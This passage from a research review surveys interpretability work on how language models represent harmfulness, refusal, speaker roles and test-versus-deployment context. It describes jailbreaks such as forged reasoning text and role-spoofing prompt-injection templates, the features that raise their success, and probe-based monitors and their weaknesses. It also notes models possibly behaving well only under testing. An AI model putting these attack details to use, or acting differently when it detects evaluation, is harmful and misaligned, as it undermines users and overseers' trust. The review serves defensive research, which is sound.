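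Next, the researchers trained a probe at each layer and template position of Llama 3 8B and ran it on jailbreak prompts. When an attack failed, the share of activations that the probe classed as harmful started low and rose steeply in the middle layers, particularly from the word "assistant" onwards. When an attack succeeded, it rose only modestly. Leong and colleagues conclude that successful attacks keep information about harmfulness from collecting in the template region. But the probes came from the same kind of comparison as Arditi and colleagues' directions, so they may have detected refusal rather than harmfulness. The model doesn't refuse when an attack succeeds, so a refusal probe would show the same pattern.

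Finally, they tried to make safety less dependent on the template region. A probe from the template's last position in layer 14 could also recognise harmful text in the model's answers. They ran such a probe on every answer token and, whenever its score passed a threshold, added the probe's direction to the activation to prompt a refusal. The table gives attack success rates. AIM is a hand-written jailbreak prompt, AmpleGCG appends strings produced by a trained generator, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

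| Attack | Gemma 2 9B, normal | Gemma 2 9B, monitored | Llama 3 8B, normal | Llama 3 8B, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The comparison covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless answers. Leong and colleagues present the monitor as a proof of concept, since it doesn't change the model's weights or the model's reliance on the template region. They also don't claim that every safety-trained model relies on that region.

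### A judgement held apart from a response

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" They compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template region in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

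At each position, the researchers averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average was closer to each unusual request, meaning a harmful request the model accepted or a harmless one it refused. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests were mostly closer to the harmful average, and refused harmless requests to the harmless average. At the end of the template region, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. Of the positions tested, only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of unusual request by harmfulness in all three models.

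The grouping at the request's last token could partly reflect shared wording or punctuation. Unlike a template token, that token varies from request to request, and the refused harmless requests came from a dataset that also supplied part of the harmless group.

Steering provides stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests produced refusals up to 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction did so up to 100% of the time. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The two directions were quite different, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

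Both directions can cause refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request, and the model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

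The harmfulness direction thus led to a refusal in one prompt and to "Certainly" in another. It behaves like a judgement about the request that the model can use for different purposes, much as Harding's account requires of a representation. A direction that merely favoured certain opening words would not have had both effects.

The comparison is harder to interpret than it looks because Zhao and colleagues added the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole input, including the template. When they restricted the refusal direction to the request's tokens, it had almost no effect. They suggest that refusal forms only after certain tokens, especially those of the template. That would fit their account, but the experiment still changed both the direction and the tokens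 it was added to.

The harmfulness directions also varied with subject matter more than the refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. For requests in that category, subtracting its own harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" every time, while subtracting the one for political campaigning did so 32% of the time. The refusal directions, which come from the template region, are similar across topics, as would be expected if they represent a general decision to refuse.

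### Replications and complications

Later studies mostly confirm that the two directions differ, but disagree about how much and where. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted both directions in five model families and found the clearest separation in Llama and Gemma, with more overlap in Mistral and Qwen. However, in their layer-by-layer results for Qwen 2.5 7B, the directions appear to overlap less than this, with cosines of only 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions overlapped most around layer 12 and separated in the late layers.

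One of their results doesn't fit well with the idea that the template region holds the final decision. In Llama, the PAIR prompts that got the model to comply raised the activation along the refusal direction and lowered it along the harmfulness direction. Such patterns may not hold in other models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared how often each jailbreak prompt got past 150 small models. The rates correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pre-training run, but at 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data.

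Different directions can still be causally connected. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the directions for recognising harm and for refusing were strongly opposed in early layers and nearly unrelated in deep layers. They then steered three models towards recognising harm on 100 ambiguous but harmless prompts.

| Model | Prompts treated as harmful | Of these, refused | Of these, answered harmfully with a warning |
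|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 93.8% | 6.2% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's recognition of harm can change without triggering refusal, but only the Llama results support this. In Mistral and Qwen, recognition nearly always led to refusal, as one would expect if a judgement about harm normally informs a separate decision about whether to refuse.

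Tests using Zhao and colleagues' question about harm have given mixed results in newer models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steered Qwen2.5 14B along a harm direction and changed 33% of its replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, a first attempt changed 23%. A stricter version, with steering vectors of equal length and a random direction as a control, changed none and pushed the replies towards "safe".

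Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much room the template region has. The participation ratio estimates how many independent directions a set of activations uses:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance along one principal direction. At the template token where the refusal direction was measured, the ratio was 14.7 in OLMo 3 7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B, 10.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8 in gpt-oss-20b. At ordinary content tokens in the first three models, it was above 30. A narrow range makes sense for a token whose word never changes. It also makes overlaps hard to interpret, because unrelated directions often line up by chance. At this token in OLMo 3, a cosine would have to exceed about 0.41 to stand out from chance.

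In OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson then patched only parts of the activation, using 42 matched pairs of requests. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the full patch's effect on the refusal direction. Copying 16 directions related to moral content reproduced 24% of that effect, but 66% of the full patch's effect on the model's moral judgement. Refusal in this model therefore seems to use little of the moral information that the judgement uses, although the size of the gap is uncertain with so few pairs. In Llama 3.1, the figures were 85% for refusal and 79% for judgement, so there was no such gap.

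Even a clear harm signal at the last token doesn't determine whether the model refuses. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 identified a request as harmful, but refusal still depended on layer 21. The intervention that showed this left 170 other pairs of refusals unchanged.

In models that reason before answering, the decision to refuse or accept a request can come later still. Reblitz-Richardson started gpt-oss-20b's reasoning with text that changed how the request looked. Text that made it look worse turned 7 of 7 acceptances into refusals, and text that made it look better turned 6 of 10 refusals into acceptances. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied requests where different reasoning led to different outcomes. It traced the decision by regenerating the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times after each sentence.

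Reasoning models also have a second template region, between the reasoning and the final answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a refusal probe's score drops sharply there in poorly aligned reasoning models, but little or not at all in better-aligned ones. When the researchers cut out the reasoning and inserted its closing token directly, the drop shrank and refusals increased. The closing tokens' effect on refusal therefore depends on the text before them.

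### Summary, decision or situation

The activations at a template token could summarize the request, such as its topic or harmfulness. They could encode a decision about the response, such as opening with an apology. Or they could represent the situation, for instance that a user has asked for something and an assistant is about to reply. A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests might succeed on any of these, since a harmful request also suggests something about the person who wrote it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) had a similar problem. It used a probe to test whether encoding a request in another form had destroyed the model's representation of harm or only kept the model from using it, but withdrew the result because the probe couldn't distinguish the two possibilities.

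Another way to narrow the choice is to check which words a direction makes more likely. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a late-layer direction for declining to answer factual questions in Qwen3-1.7B made versions of the word "as" more likely. That model's refusals often begin with "as", so the direction seems to reflect a commitment to an opening phrase rather than what the model knows. Patching, unlike a probe, can show that the answer depends on an activation. But a patch copies everything in the activation that differs between the two requests, so it doesn't identify which difference matters unless it copies one component at a time, as in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment.

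A representation of the situation is the hardest to find with these methods, because the experiments mostly kept the template fixed and varied the request. Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones cancels whatever they share, including any representation that a user is speaking and an assistant will answer. The disclaimer direction in *As a Language Model* has the same limitation.

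Zhao and colleagues varied the template once, by deleting the tokens after the request while keeping the opening tag. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Later tokens can't affect activations at earlier ones, so the activations at the end of the request, and any judgement of harmfulness encoded there, were the same in both conditions. The deleted tokens must therefore affect how the model uses that judgement. They might trigger a tendency to refuse harmful requests after an assistant header, or make it clear that an assistant is about to speak.

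Telling these accounts apart would require a mediation test, which varies the template while holding a candidate variable fixed. For example, an experimenter could keep a harmful request constant and change the role name in the final header from "assistant" to "user", which keeps every token in the same position. They would then set the activations that seem to represent the next speaker to their values under the assistant header, and check whether refusals returned to their usual rate. They would have to avoid restoring the refusal direction directly, because that would bring back refusals under either account.

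## Whether models represent who is speaking

In their work on role confusion, Ye and colleagues kept the text fixed and varied the role tag around it, the reverse of most refusal experiments.

In ordinary conversations, tags correlate with style. User messages have user tags and often sound like questions, while a model's reasoning has its own tags and contains phrases such as "The user wants". A probe trained on such conversations could learn to detect either the tag or the style.

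### A probe trained on identical text

To separate tag from style, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each one in the tags of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The five versions of a passage contain the same words, so a probe can tell them apart only by what the tag does to the model's activations. At each layer, the probe turns a token's activation h into a probability for every role r:

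P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ exp(w_q·h + b_q), summed over all roles q.

This probability is the token's score for that role. The researchers trained the probe only on tokens from the passages, not on the tags. Some templates put a reasoning block before the assistant's answer, which moves the answer later in the sequence. To control for position, the researchers filled that block with random text and added matching filler at the start of the other versions.

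They used a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which it had not seen in training.

### Style against tags

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues ran it with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table shows the average score for the role that each piece of text originally had.

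| Original role | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The reasoning text had a user score of only 2% even inside user tags. The probe had learned only from differences between tags, yet it responded to style when the tags were missing or wrong.

A larger test used 200 real conversations and four models. Each model wrote its own assistant replies, so the replies were in that model's style. The researchers then put the conversations inside tool tags, as if they were part of a web page. The table gives the scores for the text users had written.

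| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the tag alone determined the scores, the user scores in tool tags would be near zero. Tool tags had even less effect on text in the assistant's style, which had assistant scores of 85% to 98% inside them.

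The tags do have an effect, so Ye and colleagues go too far when they describe them as essentially ignored. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average user score was about 20 times the average tool score inside user tags, but only 4 times inside tool tags. The tags also have a clear effect on neutral web text, or the probe could not have learned to tell them apart. In the worked example with the web page, too, the tag mattered much less once the wording was user-like.

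### From scores to behaviour

Ye and colleagues tested whether the scores matter for behaviour using an attack that adds text imitating the model's own reasoning and concluding that a request is allowed. On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied at most 4% of the time without the forged reasoning. With it, they complied about 60% of the time overall, with rates between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models and above 80% for the others.

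The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forgeries with deliberately absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. The models seem to have acted on the forged conclusions without checking them, just as they might act on their own reasoning.

In gpt-oss-20b, the forged text had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning, even though the forged text was in the user's message. When the researchers had another language model reword each forgery to keep the argument but drop the typical reasoning style, the average score fell to 29%, and the attack success rate across the six models fell from 61% to 10%.

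Rewording might make an argument less clear or less forceful, as well as changing its style. The success of absurd arguments and the results of tests that changed one feature at a time make this less likely to explain the drop.

| Change to the forgery | Reasoning score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| The phrase "The user" replaced | 65% | 42% |
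| Five typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| All of the typical style removed | 20% | 10% |

(The paper presents these as results for gpt-oss-20b, but elsewhere it gives that model a success rate above 80%, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact rates.)

The score and the success rate fell together, but a direct trigger could also produce this pattern. In training, text in this style that concludes "we can help" usually comes before a helpful answer, so the style itself could have come to trigger compliance. Some of the cues are very small. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning starts immediately after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a text. Only the version without a space strongly raised the reasoning score. This token, like the "Okay" that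 starts Qwen3-8B's reasoning, is consistent with both explanations.

Ye and colleagues also ranked 626 attempts by reasoning score. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest band to 90% in the highest. This dose-response curve partly repeats the earlier comparison, because it pools the original forgeries, which mostly had high scores and succeeded, with the reworded ones, which mostly had low scores and failed. A similar trend among the original forgeries alone would be stronger evidence.

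### Telling the model who is speaking

To test attacks on agents, the researchers kept the malicious command the same and changed only the text around it. They wrote 212 templates for this surrounding text and hid the resulting passages in web pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise. Some templates explicitly labelled the text as coming from the user, a tool or another source. Others imitated the chat formats of other model families, sometimes with alterations, and 30 contained no hint about the role. The probe scored only the tokens of the command.

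The user was named in 24% of all templates, but in every template in the top 5% by user score. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent carried out the command 2% of the time when the user score was in the lowest band and 70% of the time when it was in the highest.

This is close to a substitution test, since a plain statement about the source moved the same score as a tag. The statements could also influence the model in other ways, so Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that includes the role each template declared:

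log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01·U + 0.84 (if the template names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool),

where U is the user score as a fraction and templates naming the assistant are the baseline. For a given declared role, a ten-point rise in the user score multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The score therefore predicts success beyond what the declaration alone would predict.

Even at the same user score, a declaration that names the user instead of a tool multiplies the odds by about 4.4. This effect would disappear if the declaration worked only through the model's estimate of the speaker and the probe measured that estimate perfectly. The probe may be imprecise, or the declaration may also affect behaviour in another way.

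### Position and the system role

For the system role, position was the strongest cue. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly tagged, 100 tokens into the sequence. Untagged text at the beginning had system scores close to 100%, while the real system message scored only about 5%. The probe can't have learned this from its training data, because every role occupied the same positions there.

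In normal use, gpt-oss-20b's system message always comes first, so an early position is good evidence for the system role. Wang and colleagues found earlier that models can learn a similar shortcut during fine-tuning. A system message in the middle of shuffled text is also very unusual for this model, so the low score may not reflect how the model treats system messages that developers deliberately insert later.

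The scores somewhat predicted which instruction the model would follow. On 160 prompts where the system message and the user disagreed, the ratio of the system score to the user score predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of 0.74. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The number of tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.59.

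### What the probe might be reading

Tags, style, plain statements and position all changed the scores of probes trained only on tags. The represented-situation account predicts this, but the idea that the model only reacts to particular tag tokens does not. The frequent mistakes about the speaker are also compatible with the account, because under Harding's definition a representation must be able to be wrong.

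However, a linear probe can merge features that the model keeps apart. Suppose the model stores the tag along a direction u and the style along a different direction v, so that h = a·u + b·v plus other terms. A role's score then depends on

w·h = a(w·u) + b(w·v) + other terms.

Training the probe on identical text makes w·u large but doesn't push w·v toward zero. Style could then raise the probe's score even if the model's later layers use tag and style separately. In a footnote, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the two are the same feature only "up to overlapping linear projections".

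Chance overlap is unlikely to explain the whole result, because user text scored as user text and assistant text scored as assistant text in all four models. But the shared feature that the probe detects may be the kind of text the model predicts next, rather than who wrote the text so far. A reasoning tag probably leads a model to predict text that sounds like reasoning, and text that already sounds like reasoning has the same effect.

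Edelman and colleagues trained role probes on whole conversations filled with random tokens, so the training data contained no style. These probes only had to separate tool output from everything else. In Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, they could detect more than 99% of forged messages with no false alarms on clean data. The forgeries ranged from imitations of a user's words alone to complete imitations of the template. Although the probes had learned only from structure, they also responded to content, which supports Ye and colleagues' main finding.

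Edelman and colleagues were more critical of the original probes, which they called "an inconsistent interpretability tool". They used Ye and colleagues' method to build more than 100 probes for each model, and even the best of these detected forgeries less reliably than Edelman and colleagues' own probes. This casts some doubt on the exact percentages in the earlier work.

The new probes also flagged every forgery that included instructions for answering questions about its source, even though such instructions had made Gemma's own answers unreliable. But the test set included only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, so the results don't show whether the probes can distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

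### How a model could learn the wrong cue

Edelman and colleagues also showed mathematically that a transformer with two layers, and one attention head in each, can track roles in several ways. In a simplified form of their construction, the network computes

z = (1 − w)·C + w·r

and treats the previous message as the user's if z is positive and as a tool's if z is negative. C is the average of log(probability in user text / probability in tool text) over nearby tokens, so it measures style. The label r is +1 for "user" and −1 for "tool", and w sets how much the label counts. As in the conflict test, evidence from wording and evidence from labels add up.

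In ordinary conversations, a message's content and its role label nearly always agree, so training on them teaches a network little about how much weight to give each. Training data without forged labels also can't teach the network to ignore them. Small transformers trained on artificial conversations relied mainly on content after instruction tuning. Further training against misleading content made them rely on labels instead, including forged ones.

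This explains how a model can track speakers almost perfectly in normal use and still fail under attack. It also shows that a model can combine several cues about the speaker with very simple computation, so a variable that responds to all of them doesn't have to be part of a detailed representation of the situation.

Larger models don't rely on style alone. Zhan and colleagues found that it can matter a great deal whether forged markers are encoded as special tokens. In the relabelling experiments, changing the role often changed whether a model pointed out an error.

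### Five internal signals compared

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared a version of the role probe with four other internal signals in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They gave each model 2,000 prompt injections and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same layout. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's response followed the attacker's instruction in substance.

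The first of the other signals measures how much attention the last token gives to the untrusted text instead of the user's task. The second is an exposure probe, trained on earlier agent runs to detect that a tool result contained an injection. The third translates activations into words the model might later use and looks for words related to attacks. The fourth is a classifier trained to separate prompts with injections from clean ones. The table gives AUROCs for separating successful and unsuccessful attacks from the harmless inputs.

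| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to untrusted text | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Words related to attacks | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Injection classifier | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role probe separated successful attacks from harmless inputs better than it separated unsuccessful attacks from harmless inputs, by a clear margin in Qwen and a slight one in Gemma. This supports a link between perceived role and compliance in two more models, and with more varied attacks than Ye and colleagues used.

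The injection classifier had the opposite pattern. An obvious attack is probably easy for the model to recognise and therefore to resist. This fits Ye and colleagues' suggestion that resistance often comes from memorised attack patterns.

Gupta and Tembey measured something slightly different from Ye and colleagues, whose agent experiment tested whether a tool's text looked like the user's. Gupta and Tembey used their probe to test whether text in a user message looked like a system instruction. They placed the untrusted text in a user message under the heading "External content", rather than in a real tool result, and averaged the system score, rather than the user score, over up to 16 of its tokens. They call their version exploratory.

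The choice of attacks may also have affected the results. To get more successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with versions that presented the hidden instruction as authoritative, which could raise both the system score and the success rate. These replacements account for 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, so they can't explain most of the difference in Qwen. Length is another possible confound, particularly since system scores depended strongly on position in gpt-oss-20b.

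The attention signal did best at identifying successful attacks. That fits the represented-situation account if a model attends more to untrusted text when it mistakes that text for an instruction from someone with authority. But a model could also attend to a command because of its wording, without representing the speaker differently.

### Attempts to steer the role variable

Ye and colleagues changed the score by changing the text. They did not steer the activations that their probes read, so the score may predict behaviour without causing it. A direct test would lower an injected command's user score by steering the activations, leaving its words unchanged, and check whether the model stops obeying the command but still obeys real users.

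In the closest result, Li and colleagues edited activations related to authorship, which changed model behaviour as well as answers about who wrote a message. They did not test prompt injection.

Other studies steered related variables. Jeong and colleagues changed which role the model itself played. In Qwen 3.5 9B, steering towards the user raised the average rating of how user-like its messages were from 1.5 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and steering towards the assistant lowered it to 1.05. This affects how the model writes, but it doesn't show how the model represents the source of incoming text. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) tried to make a model favour system instructions, but its steering vectors made the model follow instructions more, whichever role they came from.

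Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, steered which side a model follows when the system message and the user conflict. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier that used only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions. Steering along the average of four probe directions raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system message from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised it to only 16%, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether steering along its direction will work. Steering could also change which side wins without changing who the model takes to be speaking.

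Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied a variable closer to the one behind prompt injection, which is whether text is an instruction or data. They compared user messages that asked Qwen 2.5 7B to carry out a request with messages that asked it to summarise a note containing the same request. A probe distinguished instruction from data with an AUROC of 0.92, even when the link between role and quotation marks was the reverse of the one in its training data.

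Next, Yu and colleagues computed the average difference between the two kinds of message as a role direction. They patched only the component along this direction between prompts that required a weather tool and prompts that required a calculator. In the later layers, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases, while patching everything else switched it in only 4% to 7%. But both prompts were direct requests from a user, so the component along a pure role direction should barely differ between them. The direction probably also carries information about what the model is about to do. Yu and colleagues note that the prompts differed in the tool they required, not only in role.

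Steering against this direction reduced attack success from 46% to 26% in simple controlled tasks, but barely changed the 34.6% rate on AgentDojo's simulated workplace chat. A direction computed from successful and failed attacks reduced that rate to 21.2%, but it could reflect anything that differs between them, including whether the model is about to call the attacker's tool.

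## Whether probes for "test or real use" read the situation or the format

The situation includes what kind of exchange is taking place, as well as who wrote each message. The distinction researchers have studied most is whether a prompt belongs to a test or to real use, and they call a model's ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness. This ability matters for safety because if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its test results are misleading. The role probes in the last section came from identical text under different tags, but test questions and real requests usually differ in layout as well as purpose, so a probe may detect either.

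### How researchers build the probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, developed a method that later studies copied. They gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct multiple-choice questions such as whether it was aware of undergoing an evaluation, each followed by the answer "Yes" or "No". For question i, let aᵢ be the activation at the answer that affirms a test and bᵢ the activation at the other answer. The probe direction is

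v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ), scaled to length 1.

The probe scores a new prompt by averaging v·h over its tokens, where h is each token's activation. On prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, labelled as testing or deployment, the probe's AUROC was 0.816 at the best layer. Prompt length alone gave 0.584 and the number of special characters gave 0.598, so Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe wasn't relying on superficial cues.

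Both answers follow the same question, so differences in layout can't have produced the direction, but they could have produced the high score. The labelled prompts differ in more than length and punctuation, since the test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are requests from real users. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier only on which words each prompt contained, and its AUROC was 0.993. Words such as "choices" were associated with tests, and "write" and "me" with real use. Unlike the probe, this classifier was trained on labelled prompts of the same kind, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But any direction that tracks layout or source will do well on this set. Nguyen and colleagues' probe also misclassified some real users' requests as tests when they resembled benchmark problems, such as a request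 to find the three least common values in a list.

Explanations from small models refer to similar cues. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six models judge whether prompts came from tests and explain why. Layout or artificial-sounding content was the main reason in 96% of Gemma 3 1B's explanations and 66% of Gemma 3 12B's. The larger model's explanations more often mentioned the prompt's purpose or identified the prompt as part of a known benchmark. However, a model's explanation may not match the computation that produced its judgment.

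### Crossing purpose with layout

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied context (evaluation or deployment) and format (benchmark or casual) separately. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from GSM8K and two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC. The casual evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations. The casual deployment prompts were the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with real users. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages as benchmark items.

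Devbunova trained two kinds of probe on the last token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The standard probe learned from only two cells, benchmark questions and casual real requests of matched length, while the paired probe learned from all four. The table shows how often each layer-24 probe classified a prompt as evaluation.

| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
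| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | MuTual opening lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT messages, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the layout in every cell, and the results were similar at other layers. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the real requests formally but without the benchmark structure, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so tone did not explain the result. Devbunova concludes that standard probes can't reliably separate evaluation context from layout, but does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness. The result applies most directly to probes trained on benchmarks and chats, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained their main probe on pairs with the same layout.

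### One question in two layouts

To create the fourth cell, DeepSeek-V3 first selected user messages that suited a benchmark format. For a multiple-choice item, it was instructed to keep the original task, add exactly four options, leave the correct one unmarked and not mention an evaluation.

A language model wrote a pair of prompts for Singh and Chaudhary that illustrates this kind of change. In the casual version, someone adding an exercise to a high-school tutoring app asks for the probability that a card drawn from a standard deck is a heart, because they want to check the solution before releasing an update. The benchmark version states the task in one line and lists 1/4, 1/13, 1/2 and 3/13 as possible answers. If the second had been a rewrite of the first, Devbunova would have labelled it "deployment" because it began as a user's request. The standard probe would probably have classified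 it as evaluation, which would count as an error.

But the benchmark version no longer contains any sign of its origin. It leaves out the app and the reason for asking, and it adds three wrong answers, which someone who just wants the right one has no reason to supply. Suppose, using an invented number, that such items are 50 times as common in tests as in real requests. A model that starts from even odds should then give "test" a probability of 50/51, or 98%. The rewriting has changed the apparent purpose as well as the layout, so a probe that reads a represented situation should give the same result as one that reads only layout.

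The models' own judgements support this concern. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test whether models could identify the context themselves. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491, about chance. It correctly classified over 90% of the benchmark questions but almost none of the real requests rewritten in benchmark format. The standard probe may therefore have accurately read a mistaken representation, a possibility Harding's account allows.

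The casual evaluation cell has the opposite problem, because the opening line of a dialogue does not reveal that it comes from a test. Classifying it as real use is therefore reasonable. The paired probe classified all of these lines correctly, but it had trained on other lines from the same dataset, so it could have succeeded by recognising sources, such as by telling MuTual dialogues from ShareGPT messages.

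Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. This fits this explanation, because the prompts are also tests but came from sources the paired probe had not seen. However, a real user could also send a blunt harmful request, so a prompt's origin is a poor substitute for what can be inferred from its text, and the result doesn't show that the probe failed to read the situation.

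### Changing the template or the wording

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models generally had stronger probe signals. As a check, they ran GPT-OSS-20B with the Hugging Face default chat template, an imitation of OpenAI's Harmony format, and another template written in the Jinja2 template language. The default gave a substantially higher peak AUROC than either alternative.

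They suggest that the model's developers had optimised the default template, and that the alternatives reduced the model's "apparent evaluation awareness". As in the experiments that removed parts of a template, either lost information or disruption could explain the reduction, and the comparison covers only one model. It does show that the measured awareness depends on the template as well as the model, since the model's weights stayed the same.

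The wording used to build the probe can matter even more. Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as real use, then combined them into 36 pairs. The task was byte-for-byte identical throughout. Each pair gave a direction, scored by the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. The table shows three pairs on four Qwen2.5 models. Each contrasts the same description of a monitored trial with a different description of real use. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

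| Description of real use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that awareness grows with size using the first description, but that it shrinks using the third. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Four models are few for a correlation, but the slopes were largely reproducible when Noël split the scoring prompts into random halves. The Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families also showed both positive and negative correlations.

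Noël then divided the variance in the scores among its sources. Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8%. Most of the rest came from different wordings ranking the models differently. The reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(k·n)),

where M is the variance between models, W the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, I the same for scoring prompts, and R the remainder. The comparison uses k wordings and n sets of scoring prompts. A value of 1 would mean a perfectly reliable ranking. One wording and one set of prompts gave 0.018. Adding more scoring prompts could raise this only to 0.021, while adding more wordings could raise it to 0.541. These values vary by family. Differences between models accounted for 3.2% of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo 2.

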